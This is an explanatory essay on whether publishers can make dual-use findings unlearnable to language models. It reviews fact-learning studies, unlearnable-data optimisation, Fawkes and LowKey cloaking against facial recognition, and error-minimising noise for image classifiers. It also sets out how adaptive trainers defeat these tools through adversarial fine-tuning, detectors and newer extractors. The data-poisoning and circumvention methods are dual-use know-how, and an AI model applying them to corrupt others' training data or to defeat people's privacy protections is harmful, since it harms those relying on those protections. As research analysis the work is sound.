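# Can publishers of dual-use knowledge make it unlearnable to future models?

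## What it would mean for a published finding to be unlearnable

Dual-use knowledge can be used to help or to harm. An account of how a common drug works helps doctors prescribe it, but could also help someone look for a way to stop it working. Researchers publish such findings anyway, because doctors, engineers and other researchers need them. Companies now also collect these papers, along with much of the rest of the web, to train large language models, the programs behind chatbots. The models may then pass on what the papers contain to anyone who asks.

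Could a publisher release a finding in a form that people can use but models cannot learn? Researchers have built tools that attempt this for photographs, music and text, and other researchers have found ways around a number of them. To judge the tools, we need some agreement on what they would have to achieve.

The underlying risk is usually called an *information hazard*. Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines it as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The paper distinguishes data hazards, where the danger lies in specifics such as a blueprint, from idea hazards, where the idea alone is enough for a capable person to work out the rest. Altering a document can at best protect its specifics, because announcing that something is possible already releases the idea.

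Dual-use findings are also hard to identify in advance. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2019) argued in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that no clear line separates safe biological information from dangerous information, and that secrecy also does harm, because it leaves well-meaning people unable to prepare.

In December 2026, the language model developers Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They disclosed that the weaknesses existed so that defenders would move quickly to newer standards, but they withheld their methods and restricted access to the findings to avoid equipping attackers.

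Making text unlearnable to models would do little to stop the people best able to exploit a mathematical weakness, because they can read the paper themselves. Lewis and colleagues suggest that if the likely bad actors are few and sophisticated, they probably know the finding already or will rediscover it, but if they are many and unskilled, even an easily found fact can be out of reach for most of them. A language model can help unskilled people by finding an obscure result, explaining it and applying it to their question. Keeping a finding out of models therefore mainly protects against people who would not have found or understood the paper on their own.

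### Three routes from a paper to a user

Suppose a laboratory publishes a paper on talvorine, a fictional medicine, and reports that it melts at 41 °C. Pharmacists need the number to store the medicine properly, but a saboteur could use it to spoil a shipment by leaving the truck in the sun. Because the number is invented, it can't have been in any model's training data, and experimenters invent facts for the same reason. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar fact about a metal called Zorvathine, which melts when it gets colder than −10 °C.

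The talvorine fact can reach a model's user in three ways. The first is *pretraining*, the initial, large-scale stage of training on very broad data. The model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in a passage, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token slightly more probable. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed the pretraining of an open model called OLMo and inserted passages about fictional things, such as a government of Mars. They inserted the passages once in some runs and ten times, at intervals of 100 training steps, in others. After each encounter, the probability of the invented fact jumped, then fell as training moved on to other text. These gains accumulate if a fact recurs soon enough, but Chang and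 colleagues suggest that the model never learns a fact that recurs too seldom, however long training lasts.

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, mixed biographies of made-up people into web text and found that their models rarely learned a fact that appeared eight times or fewer. Most of the learning happened between about 10 and 100 appearances. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), which used larger models and a multiple-choice test, found that learning rose steeply below about 300 appearances and leveled off near 1,000.

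This sounds like good news for the laboratory, whose paper appears once. I would be a mistake to lean on it.

Whether a model learns a fact depends on how often the fact appears across all documents, and a useful number soon spreads to abstracts, review articles, product sheets and forum posts. The two sets of models were also tiny by current standards, at roughly 40 million and 360 million parameters. Chang and colleagues found that each encounter with a fact had a larger effect in a model with 7 billion parameters than in one with 1 billion.

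The second route is *fine-tuning*, further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Rarity gives no protection here, since the trainer decides how often the fact appears. O'Neill and colleagues used one model to write 24 variations on each invented fact (rewordings, questions with answers, consequences, contrasts with common belief) and trained a second model on them. For comparison, they trained the same model on a single repeated sentence. After the repetition, the model could often recite the fact without being able to use it. A lenient grader, who accepts any answer that contains the fact, scored it 26 to 28 percentage points above a strict one. With varied examples, the gap was 3 or 4 points. One copy of the talvorine paper is enough to produce such variations. If the trainer trains on rewritten versions, the laboratory's own wording, with whatever protection it carries,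 may never reach the model.

The third route involves no training. A user pastes the paper into the conversation, or a search tool fetches it, and the model answers from that text. In the tests by O'Neill and colleagues, the original model got 4% of the questions right without the fact and 91% with the fact in its prompt. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch after removing text about dual-use biology from the training data, and the models could still use such information when a prompt supplied it. So this route would stay open even if a document were perfectly unlearnable. Closing it would require text that people can understand but models cannot, which is a different problem that gets harder as models improve.

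### How altered data can spoil training

*Training loss* measures how wrong the model's predictions are on the training data, and training reduces it. For a language model, the loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If the model gives "41" a probability of 0.001 after the words "talvorine melts at", the loss is −ln 0.001, or about 6.9. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the loss drops to about 0.7. The correction that each further example produces approaches zero as the loss does.

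A *perturbation* is a small change to an image or text that people barely notice and that is meant to mislead training. Suppose the laboratory releases a thousand data sheets, each labelled by whether the compound melts below 50 °C. It adds the word "approximately" to every sheet labelled "yes" and "roughly" to every sheet labelled "no". The sheets are still just as informative to human readers. But a model can bring its loss on the labels close to zero by relying on that one word, and training then no longer pushes it to learn any chemistry. On ordinary sheets, which lack the cue, its predictions are no better than guesses. Each altered sheet is an *unlearnable example*, a training example perturbed so that a model trained on it performs badly on ordinary data.

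The laboratory cannot test this on the trainer's model, which it has never seen. Instead, it uses its own model, the *surrogate model*, and picks the pair of words that misleads the surrogate most. If the same words also mislead the trainer's model, the perturbation *transfers*.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearnable Data*, write the general problem as one optimisation inside another:

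$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathcal{J}(f_{\theta'}, D_{\text{test}}) \quad \text{with} \quad \theta' = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(f_{\theta}(x+\delta(x)),\, y)\right], \quad \|\delta(x)\|_p \le \epsilon$$

In the inner problem, the trainer looks for the parameters θ′ that minimize the average loss on the altered examples x + δ(x) with their labels y. In the outer problem, the publisher chooses the perturbation δ, keeping its size under a limit ε, so that the resulting model does as badly as possible on clean test data (𝒥 measures the damage). The publisher must choose δ before training begins, and so has to guess how the trainer will set up the inner problem.

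This definition does not quite fit the talvorine case. Unlearnable examples interfere with learning a task, meaning a pattern that the model would otherwise have carried over from many examples to new ones, whereas the laboratory wants to protect a fact. Every melting point still appears in plain figures in the thousand altered sheets, so a model that learns to predict the text could learn "41 °C" while learning nothing general about melting. The same problem applies to newer work on language models. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026) test *TextCloak*, a method that rewrites text before release, by measuring how much worse a fine-tuned model performs on new examples of the same task. A good result on that measure does not show whether the model has learned any particular sentence.

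*Machine unlearning*, despite the similar name, removes knowledge from a model that has already been trained. It therefore needs the developer's cooperation and access to the model, whereas unlearnable data has to work before training and without anyone's consent. For example, in *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released 3,668 multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, along with a method that a model's provider can use to lower the model's score on them. The later methods compared in *SAUL* (2026) all bring that score close to the 25% expected from guessing, and differ mainly in how much general knowledge the model loses.

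### Four trainers

Whether a protection works depends on whom it has to work against. Security researchers describe this in a *threat model*, a statement of who the opponent is and what that opponent knows, has, can spend and wants. Researchers in this field use the same terms inconsistently. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, call the person who alters the data the "attacker", while Zhao and colleagues call that person the "defender". "Publisher" and "trainer" are less likely to confuse readers, and four kinds of trainer cover most cases.

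A cooperative trainer leaves the talvorine paper out when the laboratory asks. Removing chosen material from the training data is called *data filtering*, and O'Brien and colleagues showed that it is practical at scale, with their strictest filter dropping between 8 and 10% of documents. The laboratory does not need to perturb the paper for this trainer, only to mark it so that a filter can recognise it. But the mark may also alert adversaries. Bostrom warned that an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may infer that the hidden thing is valuable.

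Perturbations are most likely to work against a careless trainer, who collects whatever is on the web and trains on it in the ordinary way, without looking for requests or checking for tampering.

An adaptive trainer knows the protection method, or can at least run it, and designs the training to defeat it. This is a realistic worry because a tool meant for the general public has to be available to trainers too. For text, Zhao and colleagues expect such a trainer to transform the released documents, train the model specifically to resist perturbations, or dilute the protected text with clean text from elsewhere.

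A future trainer can keep the file and try again when better models exist. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call such a trainer "oblivious" because the strategy requires no knowledge of how the publisher protected the data. The publisher cannot change a copy that the trainer has already stored. Delay helps the publisher only if the information goes stale, and a melting point, such as talvorine's 41 °C, does not.

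### What success would require

A publisher succeeds in making a finding unlearnable if no model learns it from the paper and people can still use the paper. For example, a pharmacist who opens it should be able to find the figure of 41 °C without extra trouble.

The natural test of the second condition is to train two models that differ only in whether their training data included the paper, and to see whether the one trained on the paper answers questions about talvorine any better. The test needs several kinds of question. O'Neill and colleagues used five: stating the fact, recognising it in other words, acting on it, combining it with other knowledge, and saying how it differs from what one would expect. A question that combines the fact with other knowledge might be whether a talvorine tablet would survive an afternoon in a hot car.

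Even a model that fails all of these may retain something. When O'Neill and colleagues trained a model on twenty facts in a row, using repeated sentences, it ended up unable to answer any question about many of the earlier ones. In 54 such cases, the log probability of the original statement kept a median of 69% of its increase from training. They did not show that anyone could recover the facts, but wrong answers are still weak evidence that a model has learned nothing.

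A harder problem is the *clean copy*, an unprotected version of the same information that the trainer can get from any source. *SHRED* (2026), another paper on unlearning, checks whether the documents supplied with the WMDP questions contain the knowledge that the questions test. For a substantial share of the questions they do not, and the knowledge comes from somewhere else. A publisher can therefore control a set of documents without controlling the information in them. With talvorine, the first condition for success works against the second, since any pharmacist who has understood the paper can type "talvorine melts at 41 °C" into a forum, and no perturbation survives retyping. A large dataset is easier to protect than a single number because few people would retype it.

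A publisher might reasonably settle for less than the two conditions demand, such as protection against only careless trainers, or a delay. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods to gain a delay. They can use the time to move their own systems to the newer cryptographic standards, which they plan to finish doing in the first half of 2027. A delay would help the laboratory only if the pharmacists can change something in the meantime, such as how they pack the medicine.

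## Altered photographs against facial recognition: Fawkes and LowKey

Facial recognition software identifies the person in a photograph by comparing the face with photographs already labeled with names. Clearview AI, whose service police forces use, gathered more than 3 billion pictures from social media and other websites without asking the people in them. Here the publisher is anyone who posts a picture of themselves, and the trainer is the company that collects it. The publisher wants friends to see the picture but does not want a stranger to be able to photograph them and look up their name.

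Fawkes and LowKey make small changes to a photograph before its owner posts it, to hinder facial recognition. Researchers at the University of Chicago released Fawkes, a free tool, in July 2020, and a group centred on the University of Maryland followed with LowKey in January 2021. Fawkes had more than 500,000 downloads by April 2021. Other researchers soon tested both tools.

### Moving a face without changing it

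Most recognisers rely on a *feature extractor*, a neural network that turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers called a feature vector. The developer trains the extractor on a very large set of labelled faces until pictures of the same person produce similar vectors and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. The company then runs the extractor over the pictures it has collected and stores each vector with a name. To identify a stranger, it computes the vector of the new picture and finds the nearest stored vector.

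Suppose a vector had only two numbers, so that every picture was a point on a map. Mara's posted pictures land at (1, 1), and those of Ivo, who looks a little like her, land at (3, 2). A street camera takes a picture of Mara that lands at (1, 2). That is one unit from her posted pictures and two from Ivo's, so the recogniser returns her name. If Mara had altered her pictures before posting them, so that they landed at (9, 9), they would be more than ten units from the camera's picture, and the recogniser would return Ivo's name. The matching would work as well as before, but the company would have stored Mara's name at the wrong point.

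Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, called such an alteration a cloak. Their program looks through a public collection of faces and picks a person T whose vectors are very unlike the user's. It pairs each of the user's pictures x with a picture x_T of that person, and then searches for a small change δ that brings the two vectors together:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \text{Dist}\big(\Phi(x_T),\ \Phi(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{with} \quad |\delta| < \rho$$

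Φ is the feature extractor, and ρ limits how visible the change may be.

The cloak works even if T is not in the company's store, as long as somebody there looks more like the real Mara than her cloaked pictures do. In a large store, somebody almost always does. When Shan and colleagues built a recogniser that knew only two people, cloaking protected the user 68% of the time, compared with over 99% when it knew more than six.

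Mara's software does not have the company's extractor, so it has to compute the cloak on a surrogate, and the cloak may not transfer. When the cloaks came from an ordinary surrogate, Microsoft's Azure Face misidentified every test picture, Amazon's Rekognition 34% of them, and the Chinese service Face++ none. Shan and colleagues then retrained the surrogate to withstand small perturbations, reasoning that a change big enough to fool a robust model would fool others too. Cloaks from the robust surrogate succeeded every time on all three services. However, the team ran these tests on pictures of only one of its members, uploading 50 and testing the services on another 32.

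Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger test in *LowKey*. They protected 100 people whose pictures are in FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity photographs, and for Rekognition they added a million pictures of other faces to the store. They also counted how often the right person appeared among the 50 closest matches, since police often want a list of suspects rather than a single name. The table gives the share of new pictures of protected people that each service recognised.

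| Protection | Rekognition, closest match | Rekognition, 50 closest | Azure, closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| Fawkes, strongest setting | 77.5% | 94.9% | 74.2% |
| LowKey | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% |

Fawkes had almost no effect here. LowKey pushes the vector as far as it can from where it started, rather than steering it towards another person's face as Fawkes does. It also does this on four surrogates at once, so the change can't depend on the quirks of one model. It also computes each vector both with and without blurring the altered picture, which favours broad, smooth changes that survive if the trainer blurs the pictures to clean them up.

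LowKey's changes are visible. Cherepanova and colleagues describe altered skin textures and spots, and they suspect that nobody can fool a good recogniser without visible changes. When they made the changes a little smaller, the rate at which Rekognition found the right person among the 50 closest matches rose from 2.4% to 17.2%. Large photographs were also harder to protect. In a test on ten people with full-size pictures, Rekognition still found the right person among the 50 closest matches 32.5% of the time at LowKey's strongest setting. That fell to 11% when only five pictures of each person were stored. Each extra picture gives the recogniser another chance of a close match, so protection that occasionally fails on a single picture fails far more often for someone with many pictures stored.

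### Two games

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues objected to how researchers had been testing such tools. They described the usual experiment as a *static game*. The publisher alters a set of pictures X into X_adv and gives the trainer the altered pictures with their names Y. The trainer uses these to build a recogniser f. Someone then shows f a new, unaltered picture x of the publisher. The publisher wins if f gives the wrong name and a judge agrees that X_adv still looks like X.

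In practice, the two sides continue after that game ends, so in the *dynamic game* they play in rounds. In each round the publisher posts new pictures, and the trainer may use everything it has collected so far. Both may change their methods between rounds.

Suppose that in round 1 Mara posts ten pictures altered with the best tool of 2020. The company stores them, but its recogniser fails to identify her. In round 2 she posts ten more, altered with a better tool, and the recogniser fails again. In round 3 the company finds a training method that defeats the 2020 tool but not the newer one, and rebuilds its recogniser using only her first ten pictures. The recogniser can now identify her, and whatever she posts in round 4 makes no difference, because the company no longer needs new pictures of her. Those ten pictures will serve for years, since a recogniser can reliably match a person of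 30 to pictures taken at 20.

If the trainer finds a method that resists an earlier version of the alteration, it can train on the pictures it had collected up through that version and discard the later ones. The publisher's alteration therefore has to survive every later method for as long as the face stays the same, because the trainer needs only one that works. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues reject the comparison with an arms race, in which a better weapon restores the balance, because a better version of Fawkes does not protect pictures that a company already has.

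Mara also knows less than the company does. She never finds out whether her alterations worked, while the company can download her tool.

Which side can adapt last matters more than the kind of technology. Other researchers have designed glasses, hats and make-up that fool a recogniser when the camera sees the wearer, and in that case the wearer has the advantage. Florian Tramèr, one of Radiya-Dixit's co-authors, gave the Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, the example of an airport with a known facial recognition system. A traveller can return every year in a better mask, but someone who publishes a file, whether it contains a face or a melting point, gets no second attempt.

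### A trainer who runs the tool

To test the argument, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used more than 50,000 pictures of FaceScrub's 530 celebrities. They treated 70% of each person's pictures as posted online and kept the rest for testing. In each run, they chose one celebrity as the protected user and altered all of that person's posted pictures at the tool's strongest setting. The recogniser gave each test picture the name attached to the nearest stored vector. They averaged the results over 20 runs, each with a different celebrity as the protected user.

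The first test involved a trainer who takes no precautions and uses an extractor called WebFace. The trainer's model misidentified unprotected people in 8% of new pictures and protected people in 55 to 77%, depending on the tool. So the tools worked against a careless trainer, although the model still recognised protected people in roughly a quarter to a half of their new pictures.

The adaptive trainer could run the tools as any user can, but didn't know how they worked internally. It used them to alter pictures of up to 265 celebrities other than the protected users, then fine-tuned the extractor to assign altered and unaltered pictures of a person to the same name. After that, the recogniser made no more mistakes on protected users than on anyone else. *Data Poisoning is Hitting a Wall*, a review of the work on the blog of ICLR, a machine learning conference, puts the error rate at 5 to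 8%. The tools also failed against the same extractor on a second collection of celebrity pictures that wasn't used in its training. Secret randomness for each user might block this kind of training, but neither tool had it.

Fawkes's developers had not expected this. Clearview's chief executive had suggested that cloaked pictures might even improve his company's model. Ben Zhao, whose laboratory built Fawkes, replied in UChicago News' *A new tool to protect yourself against facial recognition software* that adversarial training does not work against a poisoning attack, an attempt to corrupt a model through its training data. Shan and colleagues had tested cloaks against something close to adversarial training, a recogniser trained extensively against small perturbations of every kind. Protection fell to 64%, though a more visible cloak restored it. But a company only needs a model that resists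 the perturbation Mara used, which can no longer change, and that is much easier than resisting every possible perturbation.

An adaptive trainer can also find out who is using protection. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained a small image classifier on altered and unaltered pictures of 25 people and tested it on 20 others. With either tool at full strength, 99.8% of the pictures it flagged were altered, and it flagged 99.8% of the altered pictures. A classifier trained on Fawkes pictures but no LowKey ones still caught nearly all the LowKey pictures, though one trained on LowKey pictures missed more than half of the Fawkes ones.

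The company can use such a detector to throw out altered pictures and keep any unaltered ones. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also point out that the police might take an interest in people who try to hide, so Bostrom's warning that concealment attracts attention applies to selfies as well as to secrets.

### A trainer who waits

A future trainer avoids even this modest effort by waiting for a better extractor and running it on the old pictures. With this kind of recogniser, the company only has to compute new vectors for Mara's pictures, because they are in the store of names and need not have been used to train the extractor.

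To test how well old perturbations work against newer models, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues looked first at ordinary object recognition, where researchers have kept many models from different years. They altered pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, to fool four leading models from 2015 at once, much as LowKey does with faces. On the altered pictures, the four models never had the right label among their five best guesses. The team then showed the pictures to models that came out later. These are some of the results, counting only each model's single best guess.

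| Model | Date | Correct on original pictures | Correct on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | December 2015 | 76% | 8% |
| ResNeXt-101 | November 2016 | 79% | 15% |
| Dual Path Networks | July 2017 | 80% | 25% |
| WSL-ResNeXt-101 | May 2018 | 85% | 49% |
| SSL-ResNeXt-101 | May 2019 | 82% | 26% |
| ViT-16 | October 2020 | 83% | 57% |

Nobody had designed the later models to resist these perturbations. The improvement isn't steady, as the 2019 row shows. The team calls the perturbations "near-ineffective" by the end, which is a little strong when the best model still lost 26 percentage points. But a company that holds a dozen pictures of Mara doesn't need its model to process every one correctly.

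On faces, the original Fawkes substantially raised the error of only one extractor, WebFace, the surrogate it had used to compute its cloaks. It was ineffective against the others from the start. Version 1.0, released in April 2021, targeted a newer extractor called Celeb1M and produced a 100% error rate on it. It also worked on three other well-known extractors, but failed on MagFace, an extractor from March 2021, and on CLIP, a general-purpose image model from OpenAI that the team had fine-tuned on faces.

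LowKey held up better than Fawkes, and still worked against MagFace and all the older extractors. The fine-tuned CLIP misidentified protected users 16% of the time, compared with about 8% for unaltered FaceScrub pictures. LowKey therefore doubled the error rate, but that is too little to keep a protected user safe, because a stranger could still name them about five times out of six.

MagFace appeared a month before Fawkes 1.0, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey, so neither was strictly a future model. The experiments show that a perturbation can fail against a model built differently from the surrogates, and time matters because such models keep appearing. This is, if anything, worse for publishers, since a trainer may not have to wait for a new model. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues expect that a toolmaker could protect against CLIP by adding it to the surrogates, but only until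 the next unfamiliar model arrived.

Companies might still choose not to use robust models. Evtimov, Sturmfels and Kohno (2020) argued in *FoggySight* that these models tend to be less accurate on ordinary pictures, so a company using one would make its service worse for everyone to catch a few people who hide. The fine-tuned CLIP fits this pattern, with 92% accuracy on unaltered faces against 96.6% for MagFace.

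But a company can run both. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tried a design that runs MagFace on every picture first and uses the robust model only when MagFace finds no close match. This catches protected users because MagFace maps their altered pictures away from their real face, so an unaltered picture of them has no close match and goes to the robust model. The team set the threshold so that fewer than 2% of unaltered pictures went through both models. The combined system was at least as accurate as MagFace alone and kept most of the robust model's resistance. Users could try to get around it by colluding, each altering their pictures to match another's real face, but the company could then use its detector.

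All these experiments used curated pictures, already cropped and aligned, with one protected user at a time. These conditions are tidier than real life and may have made the trainer's job easier. However, LowKey's weaker results on full-size photographs suggest that an unknown cropping and resizing step hurts the publisher too. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also counted only the closest match, so a recogniser that ranked Mara second out of 530 people was scored as a failure, even though a detective with a list of 50 suspects would consider that a success.

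### One unaltered picture

People who had used the original Fawkes could switch to version 1.0 for their new pictures. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested whether this helped by altering half of a user's pictures with the old version and half with the new one. When version 1.0 protected all the pictures, it had fooled Celeb1M every time. With the mixed set, Celeb1M made mistakes on only 6% of the user's test pictures.

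On the map, the pictures with old cloaks stay near (1, 1), where Mara's real face lands, because those cloaks don't work on Celeb1M. The new cloaks move the other half to (9, 9). The recogniser looks for the nearest picture instead of averaging them all, so it can still match her real face to the pictures near (1, 1).

If Mara forgets to alter a picture, the effect is the same. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that one unaltered picture was enough to break the tools' protection. The clean copy problem is worse here because a face recogniser can work from one example. In *SoK*, a 2023 survey by members of the Fawkes team, Wenger, Shan and colleagues mention a case in which Clearview identified someone from a picture that showed their face faintly in a mirror.

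Nobody controls every picture of their face, because friends, newspapers and employers publish them too. Most adults also had pictures online before July 2020. A company worried about protection tools could use pictures from before the tools existed. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that even a perfect tool would have come too late for most people.

Shan and colleagues knew about this weakness from the beginning. They used a recogniser that learns a boundary around each person instead of looking for the nearest picture, which is more forgiving to the user. Even so, protection fell below 39% once more than 15% of a user's pictures were unaltered. Their remedy was for the user to open a second account under another name and fill it with pictures of a different or artificial face, altered so that their vectors fall in the same region as those of the user's real face. The recogniser then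 has two names for that region. This kept protection above 87% as long as fewer than 31% of the user's own pictures were unaltered, but in that test the user knew which extractor the company had. When the user had to allow for four possible extractors, protection stayed above 65%.

FoggySight divides the same task among many people. Volunteers alter their own pictures to make decoys, whose vectors land near those of Mara's face, so that a search for Mara returns many pictures of other people. Evtimov and colleagues tested this with 19 people. When the volunteers had the company's extractor, two to four decoys for each clean picture gave meaningful protection. Without the extractor, they needed much stronger alterations and 36 decoys per clean picture to push Azure's recognition rate below 10%. If Mara had 50 clean pictures online, the volunteers would need 1,800 decoys.

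The decoys must also come from many volunteers. If one volunteer supplies most of them, the recogniser will start to mistake Mara for that volunteer, who will then face any harm meant for her. Evtimov and colleagues recommend the scheme for creating doubt about who is in a picture, but warn that it is "absolutely not sufficient" for people who must not be found.

### What the toolmakers replied

Cherepanova and colleagues warned that specially engineered systems might get around LowKey, and told users to stay careful about what they posted. Shan and colleagues wrote that they were "under no illusion" that Fawkes was future-proof and called it a first step, but in the same paper they also wrote that they expected cloaking to keep pace as recognisers improved. Zhao told UChicago CS, his department's news service, that image-altering tools would play a significant role in the long run.

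Microsoft provided an early test of that expectation. In January 2021, half a year after the release of Fawkes, Janssen and Carton (2021) found in *An exploration of the suitability of Fawkes for practical applications* that none of the tool's settings worked against Azure's new recognition model. Emily Wenger, who led the Fawkes project with Shawn Shan, told MIT Technology Review that May, in *How to stop AI from recognizing your face in selfies*, that Azure had "suddenly somehow" become robust to cloaked pictures. The team updated Fawkes, and the new version fooled Azure again. For new users, this was the arms race that Radiya-Dixit's team say cannot exist, but the update did not help people who had already posted pictures cloaked with the old version.

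Wenger and Shan later accepted, in the Chicago Maroon, that there would always be a new model that could beat their latest cloak, but they defended the tool by saying, "We're increasing the costs for an attacker." That is a reasonable aim, because many attackers give up when an attack becomes harder, but here the added effort seems small. The adaptive trainer in the experiments needed a public set of celebrity pictures, a copy of the tool and a short round of fine-tuning, done once for all users. A trainer who waits for a better extractor does no extra work, because they would want one anyway. The tool is a real obstacle only to trainers who build a recogniser once, from whatever pictures they find, and never update it.

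This modest benefit comes with a risk of false confidence. Someone who would have kept their pictures offline may post them because they trust a tool's protection, and end up easier to find. Wenger complained to the Chicago Maroon that press coverage had inflated people's expectations of Fawkes.

By 2023 the two sides largely agreed. In their survey of more than thirty methods against facial recognition, Wenger and colleagues found none that gave strong protection against systems that keep improving. They accepted the critics' main points: faces hardly change, and a company can attack a stored picture as often as it likes and needs to succeed only once. They still saw promise in corrupting the company's store of names, as Fawkes and LowKey do, if someone could do it consistently or with a mathematical guarantee. They also suggested that social media platforms could do more than individuals,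 because a platform can alter the pictures a person's friends post and make bulk collection harder.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues put their hopes in legislation to restrict facial recognition. According to ICLR's review, the referees of their paper were reluctant to accept such a definitive conclusion, and the review argues for technical tools as a stopgap while laws catch up. But a face, like a melting point, remains useful as data, so it will still need protection when the stopgap fails.

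Fawkes had passed 840,000 downloads by May 2022. Zhao's group has since turned to protecting artists' work from image generators, with a tool called Nightshade. As of December 2026, the first cloaked pictures are more than six years old, and any company that collected them can run today's extractors on them.

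## Unlearnable examples for image classifiers

Fawkes and LowKey work against a feature extractor that somebody else has already trained. A publisher could instead try to spoil the training, so that nobody can train a useful model on the pictures. Researchers have mostly tried this on image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of categories.

Most experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small colour photographs for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten classes such as birds, ships and trucks. Random guessing gets 10% right. The model is usually ResNet-18, a fairly small image network. The experimenters train the model on protected pictures and test it on clean (unaltered) ones, so low accuracy means the protection worked.

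### Noise that minimises the error

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, introduced the basic method. The best-known kind of altered picture, the adversarial example, raises a model's loss so that the model makes mistakes. Huang and colleagues did the reverse. They looked for *error-minimising noise*, a small change that brings the loss on a picture close to zero, so that training on it hardly changes the model. They wrote the search as one minimisation inside another:

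$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f'_{\theta}(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right] \quad \text{with} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here f′ is the surrogate model and θ its parameters. The inner step adjusts the noise δ on a picture x to minimize the surrogate's loss on the correct label y. The outer step trains the surrogate on the altered pictures. The program alternates between the two, with only a few training steps at a time, and stops when the surrogate makes almost no mistakes.

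The limit ε is 8/255. A digital picture stores each pixel's red, green and blue as numbers from 0 to 255, and the noise may change each number by at most 8. Huang and colleagues took this limit from earlier research, which held that people cannot see such changes. *Reversible Unlearnable Examples* (2026) disputes that, based on its own altered pictures, and uses a limit of 4.

ResNet-18 reached 94.77% accuracy when trained on clean CIFAR-10, but only 19.93% when trained on the protected version. The noise also worked against three other networks, which scored between 19 and 29% when trained on pictures whose noise came from a ResNet-18 surrogate. In these tests, the program computed separate noise for each picture. When it instead computed one pattern per class and added it to every picture in that class, ResNet-18's accuracy was slightly lower, at 16.42%. A shared pattern takes less computation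 to make but is easier to detect.

In a test on faces, Huang and colleagues protected 50 people in a training set of more than 10,000. The resulting classifier named those 50 correctly in 16% of new pictures, compared with 86% for everyone else. But when they used the model to judge whether two pictures showed the same person, it still did well on the protected people, because it had learned a good feature extractor from the others. They concluded that stopping a model from learning a feature extractor is much harder than stopping it from learning a class.

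### A telltale pixel

Suppose a publisher has a thousand photographs of cats and dogs and paints the top-left pixel white in every cat photograph and black in every dog photograph. A simple model uses two cues. The ear cue u is +1 if the ears look like a cat's and −1 if they look like a dog's, and is right in 80% of the photographs. The pixel cue v runs from −1 for black to +1 for white, and is always right in the altered photographs. The model computes a score au + bv and gives "cat" the probability 1/(1 + exp(−score)).

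Both weights, a and b, start at zero, so every photograph gets a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. In each training step, a photograph pushes each weight in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct animal. The push is upwards if that weight's cue was right and downwards if it was wrong. At the start, the average push is 0.5 on the pixel weight and 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.3 on the ear weight, so the model begins to learn both cues.

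By the time the pixel weight reaches 5, the average loss is below 0.01 and training barely changes the weights. The ear weight has stalled at about 0.7, half of what it would reach without the telltale pixel.

In ordinary photographs, the corner pixel shows whatever is behind the animal. If every brightness is equally common, the ears determine the model's answer only when 5|v| is less than 0.7, which is about one photograph in seven. In the rest, the background determines its answer, and the model is right half the time. Its overall accuracy is about 54%, compared with 80% for a model trained on the original photographs.

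A single pixel has to change a lot to have this effect. One-Pixel Shortcut, a real method that works in much the same way, sets no limit on how far the pixel may change. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023) found that this method held ResNet-18 to 15.35% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Error-minimising noise makes much smaller changes across the whole picture.

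The ears are still in the photographs, though. The model has also learned something about them, since it would be right 80% of the time if someone painted the corner pixel grey in every test photograph. Most ways of defeating unlearnable examples exploit one of these two facts.

### Adversarial training and the robust noise

Huang and colleagues found the first weakness in their own method, which was *adversarial training*. In adversarial training, the trainer changes each picture, within some limit, in whatever way most raises the model's loss, then trains the model on the result. With the cats and dogs, this would swap the two classes' corner pixels, so the model would have to rely on the ears. A model trained this way on CIFAR-10 pictures protected by error-minimising noise reached 79% accuracy.

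Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, tried to prepare the noise for this by adding a third step to the search:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\|\delta^u\| \le \rho_u}\ \max_{\|\delta^a\| \le \rho_a}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f'_{\theta}(x+\delta^u+\delta^a),\,y\big)\right]$$

The publisher's noise δᵘ now has to keep the loss low even after the trainer adds the most damaging change δᵃ. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 on clean test pictures as the trainer's limit ρₐ increases. The publisher's limit ρᵤ is always 8/255, and the robust noise is designed for a trainer's limit of 4/255.

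| Trainer's limit | Clean data | Error-minimising noise | Robust noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 94.66% | 13.20% | 27.09% |
| 1/255 | 93.74% | 22.08% | 28.21% |
| 2/255 | 92.37% | 71.43% | 30.69% |
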